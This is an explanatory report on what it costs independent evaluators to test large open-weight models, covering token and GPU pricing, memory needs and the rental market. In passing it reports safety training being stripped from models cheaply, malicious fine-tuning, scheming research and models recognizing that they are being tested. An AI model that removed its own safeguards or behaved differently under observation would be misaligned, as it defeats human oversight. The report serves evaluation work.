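# Compute and cost barriers facing independent evaluators of open-weight models

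## Open-weight models and the outsiders who test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. They hold nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone with the file and some code to load it can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, stay on company machines, and outsiders can use them only through a website or a programming interface. Most of the capable open-weight models are currently Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

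Calling a model "open" usually means only that its weights can be downloaded. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the work. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outside tester can therefore observe what such a model does, but usually can't check whether the test questions were in its training data.

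### How a model runs, and where

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a finished model this way is called inference, and each new token requires an enormous number of multiplications with the model's weights. Nearly all large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) because GPUs can do thousands of these multiplications at once. The weights must be in the GPU's own memory for the model to run at a useful speed. The largest models don't fit in the memory of any single GPU, so they need several working together.

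Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. For example, the Qwen3 family, which Lambert lists among the key releases of 2025, includes Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters in total, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token. The active count largely determines how much arithmetic a token takes, and so its speed and cost. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may send the next token to any expert, so all of them must be loaded. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be cheap per token and still need a much larger machine than an evaluator with one GPU has.

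Testers can self-host an open-weight model or use a hosted API (application programming interface). Self-hosting means running the downloaded weights on GPUs that the tester owns, rents or has been allocated. With a hosted API, an inference provider, which may be the developer or a third party, runs the model on its own machines and sends back the outputs. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that testers who rent GPUs pay by the hour, while API customers usually pay by the token. Self-hosters can keep the same version of the model for as long as they like and alter it freely. API customers need no hardware, but the provider can change the model without notice.

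### Release and accessibility

Solaiman and colleagues use "release" for the decision to make a component available, and "access" for what people then need to use it. They divide access into resourcing (computing and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools, skills) and utility, which includes documentation. Debates about openness tend to consider only release, but a model can be fully released and still inaccessible to most of the people who might want to examine it.

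Their comparison covered four leading models of early 2025, two of them open-weight. Running the larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1 locally, even compressed, required at least eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which cost about $200,000 at the time. The two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran on hardware their developers supplied. For someone who only wanted to ask the model questions, the closed models were easier to access unless a provider hosted the open one.

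When a developer publishes a model's weights, users no longer need the developer's permission to run it, but they must find their own hardware. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device while others require specialized hardware, and the serious safety questions mostly concern the second kind.

The same hardware barrier also slows down people with bad intentions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that misuse of the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise. This is only partly reassuring because, as the framework also explains, one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for much less skilled users to download and run directly. Testers can download the stripped copy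 too, but every group that wants to check it for itself needs the compute to run it.

### The people outside

An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model and can choose its methods and publish its findings. That freedom may not survive when the developer supplies the computing. Independent evaluators include university groups, nonprofits, small firms and individuals working on their own time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names several better-known organisations: Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend; METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks; the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing; and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity.

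Some outsiders test a model's capabilities directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Others review the developer's own tests, as METR (2025) did for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had maliciously fine-tuned the model to see whether it could reach a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR reviewed the methodology of those experiments, starting from an early draft and preliminary results that OpenAI shared. It did not attempt a holistic assessment of the model or take a position on whether OpenAI should release the weights. A review like this can catch a badly designed experiment using little computing power, but it depends on what the developer shares.

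State institutes are also outside the developer, but unlike the groups above, they have public budgets and government mandates. A university lab has to find its own GPUs, though it can choose its own questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. Governments can change an institute's mandate, as the US did in 2025 when it refocused its center on national security.

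### Why outside tests matter for these models

A company that serves a model only through its own API can still update the safety filters, monitor use, revoke access, or shut the system down after launch (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). It loses these controls once the weights are public. A developer can choose to release a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall them once people have copies. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw the week after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

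Users can also change the safeguards. Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls trivial. Refusal training is part of the weights themselves and takes slightly more work to undo. Among the experiments that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects, Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues did much the same to a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning API, so the weakness isn't unique to open weights, although the developer of a closed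 model can withdraw the service. By late 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) had counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

A safety test of an open-weight model as released shows how it behaves with its safeguards in place, but many people will use modified versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include its behavior under malicious fine-tuning. Some developers already help outsiders test modified versions. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a fully open Swiss model, the developers removed the internal pattern that produces refusals from a copy of each release candidate and gave external evaluators access to these "abliterated" versions. Without such help, testers have to modify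 the model themselves, which takes compute before testing even starts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies this need for compute as one of the obstacles to evaluating the thousands of models now in circulation.

The many small open-weight models probably add little danger, because better closed ones are already available. Tse and colleagues accept a version of this argument and recommend only light measures for releases well below the frontier. The argument is much weaker for the few models that need the most hardware to test, because the leading open models are not well below the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of proprietary ones, and on 3 December 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

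The public also can't assume that governments check these models before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes them, but the administration has disclosed too little about the program to be certain. Some developers arrange outside checks. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, let vetted security partners evaluate the model before it published the weights, though Z.AI co-wrote that account.

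The broadest count of current practice comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly developed around closed models, miss the risk factors that open weights introduce, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches that take those factors into account. Only one family met all four of their criteria, labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The reviewers chose the criteria themselves, so a demanding standard may partly explain why only one family met all four, but it less easily explains why most met none.

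### Which tests need the weights

Evaluators face the hardware problem only when their tests require a downloaded model, and not every test does. The best evidence comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They then reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, of which 137 had used one, and sorted the uses of both open and closed models into eight kinds.

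Prompting, meaning any study of a model through its inputs and outputs, is the only use that doesn't require the weights. It covers a great deal of safety work, including tests of capability and alignment, and the researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else. Five uses were possible only with the weights: further pretraining to extend a model's general knowledge, compression, combining models, hardware benchmarking, and direct modification. Some closed APIs offer fine-tuning and examination of a model's internals, but in such limited form that most of the studies doing either one used open weights.

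Safety evaluators can measure how often the released model answers dangerous questions by prompting it through a hosted API. They usually need the weights to test what the model does after someone has trained away its refusals, or to look inside it for signs of deception.

The CSET sample can't show how common each kind of work is, because the authors picked papers by model name and, for the most popular families, by citation count. A more important limit is that most of the open models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Miller and colleagues say models of that size can likely run on a single GPU or a small cluster, and that smaller models attract researchers with little compute. Nearly 90% of the papers had academic authors. The study therefore shows what people do with models they have the compute to run, but not how much of that work would still happen on a model many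 times larger.

Research on outside access has mostly concentrated on how developers can let outsiders in safely, rather than on compute and cost. Hurel and colleagues wrote their report on the subject for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, which held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all. The report, which Google supported, sorts access into levels. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. It then matches types of access against security risks such as model theft. The report covers only closed models, which is reasonable given its purpose, but much of the problem it addresses disappears once the weights are public. A person who downloads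 an open-weight model already has most of white-box access, usually without the training data, and doesn't have to persuade a developer, but they may not have a machine that can run the model.

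## What a safety evaluation costs

Because hosted APIs charge by the token and rented GPUs by the hour, a test can be cheap one way and expensive the other.

### Paying by the token

Through an API, an evaluation costs roughly:

```
items × runs × tokens per item × price per token
   + judge + sandbox + staff
```

An item is one question or task, and the number of runs is how many times the model attempts each item. Providers charge less for input (the text the tester sends) than for output (the text the model writes), so their costs are calculated separately. A judge is a second model that scores the first model's answers, and its tokens are billed separately. A sandbox is an isolated computer where an AI agent can run commands without damaging anything outside it. Staff spend time setting up the test, fixing what breaks and reading the results.

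The token count is easy to get wrong. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. In a conversation, the harness (the software that sends items to the model and records the answers) also resends the whole conversation on every turn. Providers can cache, or store, their processing of the repeated text and charge less for it. *E2SIM* (2026), a study that simulates everyday human behavior, counts reasoning tokens once, as output, and adds a 25% surcharge for writing new text to the cache. The actual bills were about 2% lower than these estimates, so the formula works well if the tester keeps good records.

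GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters, is a convenient example. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai launched it in June 2026 at prices per million tokens of $1.40 for input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. Z.ai's *Pricing* page listed the same rates for the previous version, GLM-5.1. SemiAnalysis dates the release of GLM-5.3 to 14 August, so these are no longer the prices of Z.ai's newest model.

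A short safety test might use the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard set for measuring how often a model complies with such requests. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) used it to test another large open-weight model. If GLM-5.2 writes 2,000 tokens per request, including its reasoning, the test produces 626,000 output tokens, which cost about $2.75, plus a few cents for the prompts. A model that refuses at once would write far less. Agarwal's full audit, carried out by one person, used about 6,000 single-turn items on topics including honesty, persuasion and hazardous knowledge. At 2,000 tokens each, one pass through all of them would cost about $53 at GLM-5.2's prices.

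The judge can cost more than the model it scores. If a judge reads 2,500 tokens and writes 300 for each of the 313 answers (also assumed figures), it costs about $1.50 at GLM-5.2's prices. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) considered a single verdict too noisy, so in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* they had three judge models grade each answer three times. At nine verdicts per answer, judging would cost about $13.60, nearly five times as much as generating the answers.

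Agent tests cost more because the conversation keeps growing. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave AI agents 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured how far each agent got toward a working exploit within 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version of the same 41 tasks for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

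Assuming the agent uses all 300 turns on every task and rereads an average of 50,000 tokens per turn, the evaluation takes 12,300 turns and 615 million input tokens. The input costs about $160 if all of it is cached and about $860 if none of it is. If the agent also writes 1,000 tokens per turn, output adds $54.

With caching, this comes to about $5.20 per task. Lee and Brumley's actual average for GLM-5.1, which had the same token prices, was $6.49 per attempt. The assumptions are therefore plausible, although errors in the number of turns and the conversation length could be offsetting each other.

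Evaluators don't always get the cache discount. When Lee and Brumley sent requests directly to the developers' APIs, roughly 99% of them hit the cache. When they sent the same kind of work through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to many providers, none of the requests did. The direct connection halved the cost without changing the scores. The saving in the worked example is larger, partly because the example leaves out output tokens, which cost the same with or without caching.

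### Paying by the hour

For self-hosting, the formula is:

```
GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour
   + setup + judge + sandbox + staff
```

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor for one hour. The total includes idle time, because the evaluator pays for the machine whether or not it is producing tokens. Setup means downloading and loading the weights, installing the software that runs the model, and checking that everything works. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out configuration errors. An evaluator renting GPUs would pay for this setup time too.

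*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) puts the price of an hour on an Nvidia H100 at $2.50. If a large model needs eight of these GPUs, the machine costs $20 an hour. Generating the StrongREJECT answers through an API costs $2.75, which would rent that machine for about eight minutes, possibly not long enough to load the weights. The agent test costs $214 in API fees, which would rent it for almost 11 hours. That might be enough to finish the test if the harness ran many tasks at once.

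An API is cheap for small tests because the provider spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers. Evaluators who host a model themselves have to keep the hardware busy with their own work to bring down the cost per test.

### Questions, agents and training

The EvalEval Coalition gathered cost figures in April 2026 for very different kinds of tests. In a fixed-question test, the model answers each item once. In an agent test, the model uses tools to work through a task over many turns. A third group of tests requires training a model as part of the test, so the evaluation needs GPUs even if the model under test runs behind an API.

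Running HELM, a large set of fixed-question tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees per closed model. Each open model took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours. Testing 30 models on 42 scenarios cost roughly $100,000 in total, so fixed-question tests can be expensive at large scale.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent rollouts, using nine models and nine benchmarks. A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and each cost about $1.84 on average. Costs varied widely, and a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829.

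The tested model's price explains only part of this range, because the harness also affects cost. The coalition cites a $22,000 study that found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, depending on how the researchers configured the agent. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 cost $51 per attempt in Lee and Brumley's plain harness and $10 in OpenAI's own tool, Codex, where it also got further on one of the bugs. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another 42% for $171.

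PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including training models, and costs about $9,500 per agent. Most of this is the agent's API use, at $400 a paper, and the judge model adds $1,320 in total. Using OpenAI's o1 as the judge would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice the cost of running the agent. Because many groups can't afford the full benchmark, OpenAI also made a version that only checks the code, which costs about $4,200.

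The figures below are the coalition's, each for one evaluation of one model or agent.

| Test | Kind | What it involves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM (2022) | Fixed questions | 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 by API, or 540–4,200 GPU-hours |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Agent | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Agent | General assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Training | 7 research engineering tasks, 8 hours each | $140–$840 for GPUs |
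| The Well | Training | 80 training runs on scientific data | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | Training | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Training | 20 papers to replicate | about $9,500 |

These are nearly all capability tests, and many of the highest figures come from expensive closed models. The coalition illustrates the price range with Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $75 per million output tokens, 17 times GLM-5.2's launch price. It concludes that academic groups, safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits when they evaluate frontier agents. That seems right for the most expensive closed models and for tests that require training, especially when an evaluator repeats each run to see how much the results vary. It is less convincing for open-weight models that someone else hosts.

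Garg and colleagues gave 26 models 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an attack, searches security logs and writes a rule to detect the intrusion. At list prices, the 50 tasks cost $13 with GLM-5.2, $32 with Kimi K3 and $50 with Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3-flash, another open-weight model, scored as well as any of them for $2. These are small sums for a university lab, but the tasks are defensive security work, so they test safety only indirectly.

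The coalition's figures don't include the cost of training a tested model to stop refusing requests. Lermen and colleagues did this to a Llama 2 model for less than $200, but GLM-5.2 has more than ten times as many parameters. A token price helps here only if the provider offers fine-tuning. The evaluator then also has to pay to test the modified model.

### What safety tests have cost

Neither Agarwal nor CAISI published a cost for their safety work, but some other evaluators have. Lee and Brumley's prices are useful because they tested a dangerous capability, building exploits, in open-weight and closed models on the same tasks. They gave each model three attempts at each of the 41 bugs, or 123 in total. At their average prices, that comes to about $670 for Kimi K2.6, $800 for GLM-5.1, $6,300 for GPT-5.5 and $25,000 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available at the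 time.

The cheapest models were also among the weakest. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs, while neither of the two open-weight models achieved it on any. A more capable open-weight model might work longer on the same test and so cost more, even at the same token price.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gives the cost of a much simpler security test, which measures how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. This is a risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. The researchers generated 199,840 answers for an estimated $1,160. About 40,000 of these came from DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, and cost $11.11. The same number from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $427. Earlier versions of the paper put the total at $861, and the stored records don't reproduce the old figures for Anthropic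 and Google. The costs researchers publish for their own tests are apparently not always reliable.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) gives older estimates, at April 2025 prices, of the cost of running three tests from Inspect Evals, an open-source collection that the UK's AISI helped create. Two of the models covered, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.2-90B, were open-weight.

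| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.2-90B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (assistant tasks) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

These models are now out of date, but the large price gap between closed and open-weight models already existed. Since then, the tests have become more demanding. In 2025, running all of Cybench with DeepSeek-R1 cost $1.57. A year later, a single attempt at one ExploitBench bug with GLM-5.1 cost about four times as much.

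### Why some evaluations cost almost nothing

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, report one of the lowest prices for a large experiment. They tested whether emotional stories sway models that are supposed to follow fixed rules when deciding on loans, grade appeals and emergency-room priority. In one example, a mortgage applicant's credit score is just under the threshold, and the model should refuse the loan whether the prompt adds a story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. The stories barely changed the models' decisions. The main experiment, in February 2026, collected 16,564 valid responses from eight models for $5.35 and took about nine hours on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory and no rented GPUs.

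Chun and Elkins argue that this cost shows rigorous evaluation is possible without a large compute budget, and it does show this for tests like theirs. One of the eight models was DeepSeek V3-0324, an open-weight model far too large for a single GPU, and evaluating it cost 86 cents.

Their test was cheap mainly because the answers were short. The models returned a decision and a few supporting facts in a fixed format, which took about 160 tokens on average. A program could read the decision directly, so they didn't have to pay for a judge, and each item took only one turn, so they didn't have to resend a growing conversation. They also chose inexpensive models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $2.72, about half the total, while Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B together cost 7 cents.

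If each of the 16,564 responses had been 2,000 tokens long, the output alone would have cost about $146 at GLM-5.2's launch price. Reasoning models often write that much or more. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that running that open-weight model through the firm's capability tests cost $371 and used about 82 million reasoning tokens. GLM 4.7 used about 160 million on the same tests. By contrast, *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which checks whether API vendors serve the model they advertise, requests single-token answers. At the rates it records for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 600 such requests cost about a third of a cent.

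Evaluators can also save money by waiting longer for answers. Doubleword, an inference provider, charges $3.00 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 in real time but $1.50 in batches, where customers submit many requests together and collect the answers later. At the batch price, the StrongREJECT answers would cost 94 cents. Batching works well for fixed questions, which don't depend on one another, but poorly for agents because each turn has to wait for the result of the last one.

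Limiting the number of turns also saves money, but it can change the result. In Garg and colleagues' tests, an agent that ran out of turns scored zero for the whole task, even for steps it had already passed. Raising the limit from 70 messages to 300 increased the cost of testing Kimi K3 only from $27 to $32. DeepSeek-v4-flash had run out of turns on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 with the higher limit.

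The $5.35 also covers only the main experiment. Chun and Elkins ran further tests to rule out other explanations, such as the models obeying an instruction to ignore the stories. They estimate that replicating everything would cost about $65. Neither figure includes the time they spent writing the scenarios and analyzing the results.

For tests that cost little to run, staff time is probably the largest cost. Volunteers who adapt published benchmarks for Inspect Evals work in five-week cohorts, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. Reviewers then read the logs by hand to check that failures come from the model and not from a broken tool. Agarwal's audit also needed manual work. To check two judge models, Agarwal read 100 transcripts and marked whether Kimi K3 had recognized that it was being tested. One judge's answers matched Agarwal's 93% of the time, and the other's matched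 73% of the time.

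## The hardware a large model needs and the market for renting it

Self-hosting starts with finding a machine that has enough GPU memory to hold the model.

### How much memory a model takes

The weights take up a predictable amount of memory:

```
memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter
```

SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* gives GLM-5.2's exact size as 753,329,940,480 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. That comes to 1,507 gigabytes (GB), or about 1.5 terabytes (TB). *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists the download at 1.51 TB, which matches this calculation.

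Evaluators can also run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Quantization saves memory but can change the model's behavior. GLM-5.2 takes about 753 GB at 8 bits and about 400 GB at 4 bits, including the scaling factors stored in the 4-bit file.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2. Its developer, Moonshot AI, trained it to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form. Each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, for a total of roughly 1.5 TB. The two models therefore take about the same amount of memory as released. At 16 bits, Kimi K3 would take 5.6 TB.

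Nvidia's data-center GPUs usually come in servers of eight. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, an H200 has 141 GB and a B300 has up to 288 GB. The table gives the number of eight-GPU servers needed to hold the weights alone.

| Model and precision | Weights | H100 servers (640 GB each) | H200 servers (1,128 GB each) | B300 servers (about 2,300 GB each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, 16 bits | 1,507 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
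| GLM-5.2, 8 bits | 753 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2, 4 bits | about 400 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | about 1,500 GB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 2.5 bits | 965 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A machine with eight H100s costs $20 an hour at the EvalEval Coalition's price, but it can hold GLM-5.2 only if the model is quantized to about 4 bits. Fitting the 8-bit version on a single server requires H200s or newer GPUs.

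The server also needs memory to store intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. GLM-5.2 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 90 kilobytes per token, so a 50,000-token conversation takes 4.5 GB and one that fills the model's limit of roughly a million tokens takes about 94 GB.

Running all 41 ExploitBench tasks at once, with 50,000 tokens of context each, would take about 184 GB of GPU memory on top of the weights. An H200 server has about 375 GB left after loading 8-bit GLM-5.2, which is enough if the context memory is divided among the GPUs. But some ways of splitting a model keep a full copy of the context memory on every GPU, in which case only about ten tasks fit at once and the rest have to wait.

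### Squeezing Kimi K3 onto one server

Kimi K3 is too large for one H200 server even at 4 bits. vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a repackaged 4-bit version, needs two servers with sixteen GPUs in total. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the expert blocks, which hold most of the parameters, to an average of 2.5 bits and leaves the rest of the network at its original precision. This version is 965 GB and fits on one H200 server with about 160 GB to spare.

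Renting one server instead of two cuts the cost in half. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists a median advertised price of $4.61 per GPU-hour for an H200 in November 2026, so the saving is about $37 an hour. The compressed copy handles about 729,000 tokens of context, compared with just over a million for the original. In QuantTrio's measurements, it generated about 57 tokens per second for one request and a combined 800 to 900 for 64 simultaneous requests.

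The main risk is that nobody knows how much the compression changed the model. QuantTrio stored the expert weights in 59 of the 93 layers at 2 bits. The typical error at 2 bits is about 45% of the typical size of a weight, compared with about 4% at 4 bits. Errors in the weights don't translate directly into wrong answers, and QuantTrio ran no formal benchmarks. It tells users to test the copy themselves.

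vessl did test its 4-bit version, on four capability benchmarks. The scores were all within two standard errors of those Moonshot published, for example 92.9 against 93.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This is fairly reassuring about 4 bits, although vessl's harness differed from Moonshot's and none of the four benchmarks measures safety. It says very little about 2.5 bits. An evaluator who found that the smaller copy refused fewer harmful requests couldn't tell whether Kimi K3 itself does so without also running the original. The copy is more useful for preparation, such as debugging a harness before renting the second server.

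### Why modified models cost more to test

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common setup, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient (used to update the weight) and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Each training step also needs memory for temporary results. Without counting those, GLM-5.2 would take about 12 TB, eight times as much as running it at 16 bits.

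Adapters greatly reduce the memory needed for training. The evaluator leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added weights need the full 16 bytes each. If the adapters add 1% to GLM-5.2's parameters, they take about 120 GB, and the unchanged weights take the usual 1.5 TB. Lermen and colleagues used this approach on Llama 2.

The table applies the same arithmetic to both models on B300 servers, at Sarı's November median of $9.32 per GPU-hour, or about $75 per server-hour. It assumes that adapters add 1% and that Kimi K3's unchanged weights stay at 4 bits.

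| Training | Memory | B300 servers | Rent per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, adapters | 1.6 TB | 1 | $75 |
| GLM-5.2, full fine-tuning | 12.1 TB | 6 | $447 |
| Kimi K3, adapters | about 2 TB | 1 | $75 |
| Kimi K3, full fine-tuning | 44.8 TB | 20 | $1,491 |

These are minimums. Kimi K3 with adapters would leave only about 300 GB free on a B300 server, so in practice it might need a second server.

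The length of a training run matters at least as much as the hourly rent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b that METR reviewed. The paper assumes an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, though the fine-tuning itself may have cost a different amount. At the November median, $1 million would rent one server of eight H200s for about three years. An outsider needs a budget on that scale to check a worst-case claim of this kind, even for a model with about a sixth of GLM-5.2's parameters.

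The evaluator then has to run the modified model, often with no other customers to share the cost. They usually have to run the original as well, to see what the modification changed. Adapters help here too, because one server can load the original weights once and run both models by switching the adapters on and off.

### Ways to rent a server

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and they rent out GPUs alongside many other services. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Both usually offer on-demand, spot and reserved rental.

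With on-demand rental, the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. This suits evaluation work best, but on-demand machines are also the first to run out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers set a fixed on-demand price and seldom change it, so in a shortage the machines sell out before the price rises. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI labs find GPUs, reported in spring 2026 that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers were holding on to the machines they had.

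Spot rental is cheaper because the provider can take the machine back. Sarı puts the median discount at about 46%, both for the newest GPUs and for the group that includes the H100 and H200. An interruption does little harm to a fixed-question test if the harness saves each answer as it arrives, but an agent may have to restart its task. Any replacement server must also first load hundreds of gigabytes of weights. Spot prices can also rise very high. During the shortage, according to SemiAnalysis, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s, the B300's immediate predecessor.

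Reserved rental means committing for months or years, usually in return for a lower price. Sarı's November medians for the H100 are $3.26 per GPU-hour reserved and $3.92 on demand. They come from different groups of providers and mix contracts of different lengths, so the gap isn't a discount that any particular customer could get. At $3.26, eight H100s cost about $228,000 for a year, whether or not the customer uses them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* assumes that customers prepay 25% on contracts of three months or more, which would be about $57,000 here. An evaluator who tests a new model for a week every few months would waste most of the year's rental.

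Buying has the same problem. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* puts the median asking price of a new eight-GPU server at $324,438 with H100s and $544,280 with B300s. At November's median on-demand rate, the price of the B300 server would rent one for about 7,300 hours, or ten months of continuous use. A lab that used the server a tenth of the time would need more than eight years to save that much in rent, and it would also have to pay for electricity, cooling and repairs.

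Providers also differ in the minimum number of GPUs they will rent out. VPSBenchmarks' *GPU Plans for NVIDIA H200* lists Amazon's and Microsoft's H200s only in sets of eight. This doesn't affect someone testing GLM-5.2, but an evaluator whose model fits on one GPU would pay for seven they don't need. In early 2026, some of the largest neoclouds had an even higher minimum and no longer rented out single servers, according to SemiAnalysis. When the firm looked for eight servers of H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Full fine-tuning of GLM-5.2 would take even more, eleven H200 servers.

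Some smaller companies are more flexible. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* lists H200s for rent one or eight at a time at $4.59 per GPU-hour, or $2.29 at the spot rate, and advertises more than a thousand for immediate use. This is a sales page, but its prices are close to Sarı's median.

The large clouds also set quotas on how many GPUs of each type an account may use. A new customer has to request an increase and wait for approval. There is little evidence on how long this takes. The Jarvislabs page gives a first-hand account of a machine-learning competition that ended long before Amazon approved an entrant's request, but this happened years ago, and Jarvislabs competes with Amazon. An evaluator who wants to publish within days of a model's release should probably still apply well in advance.

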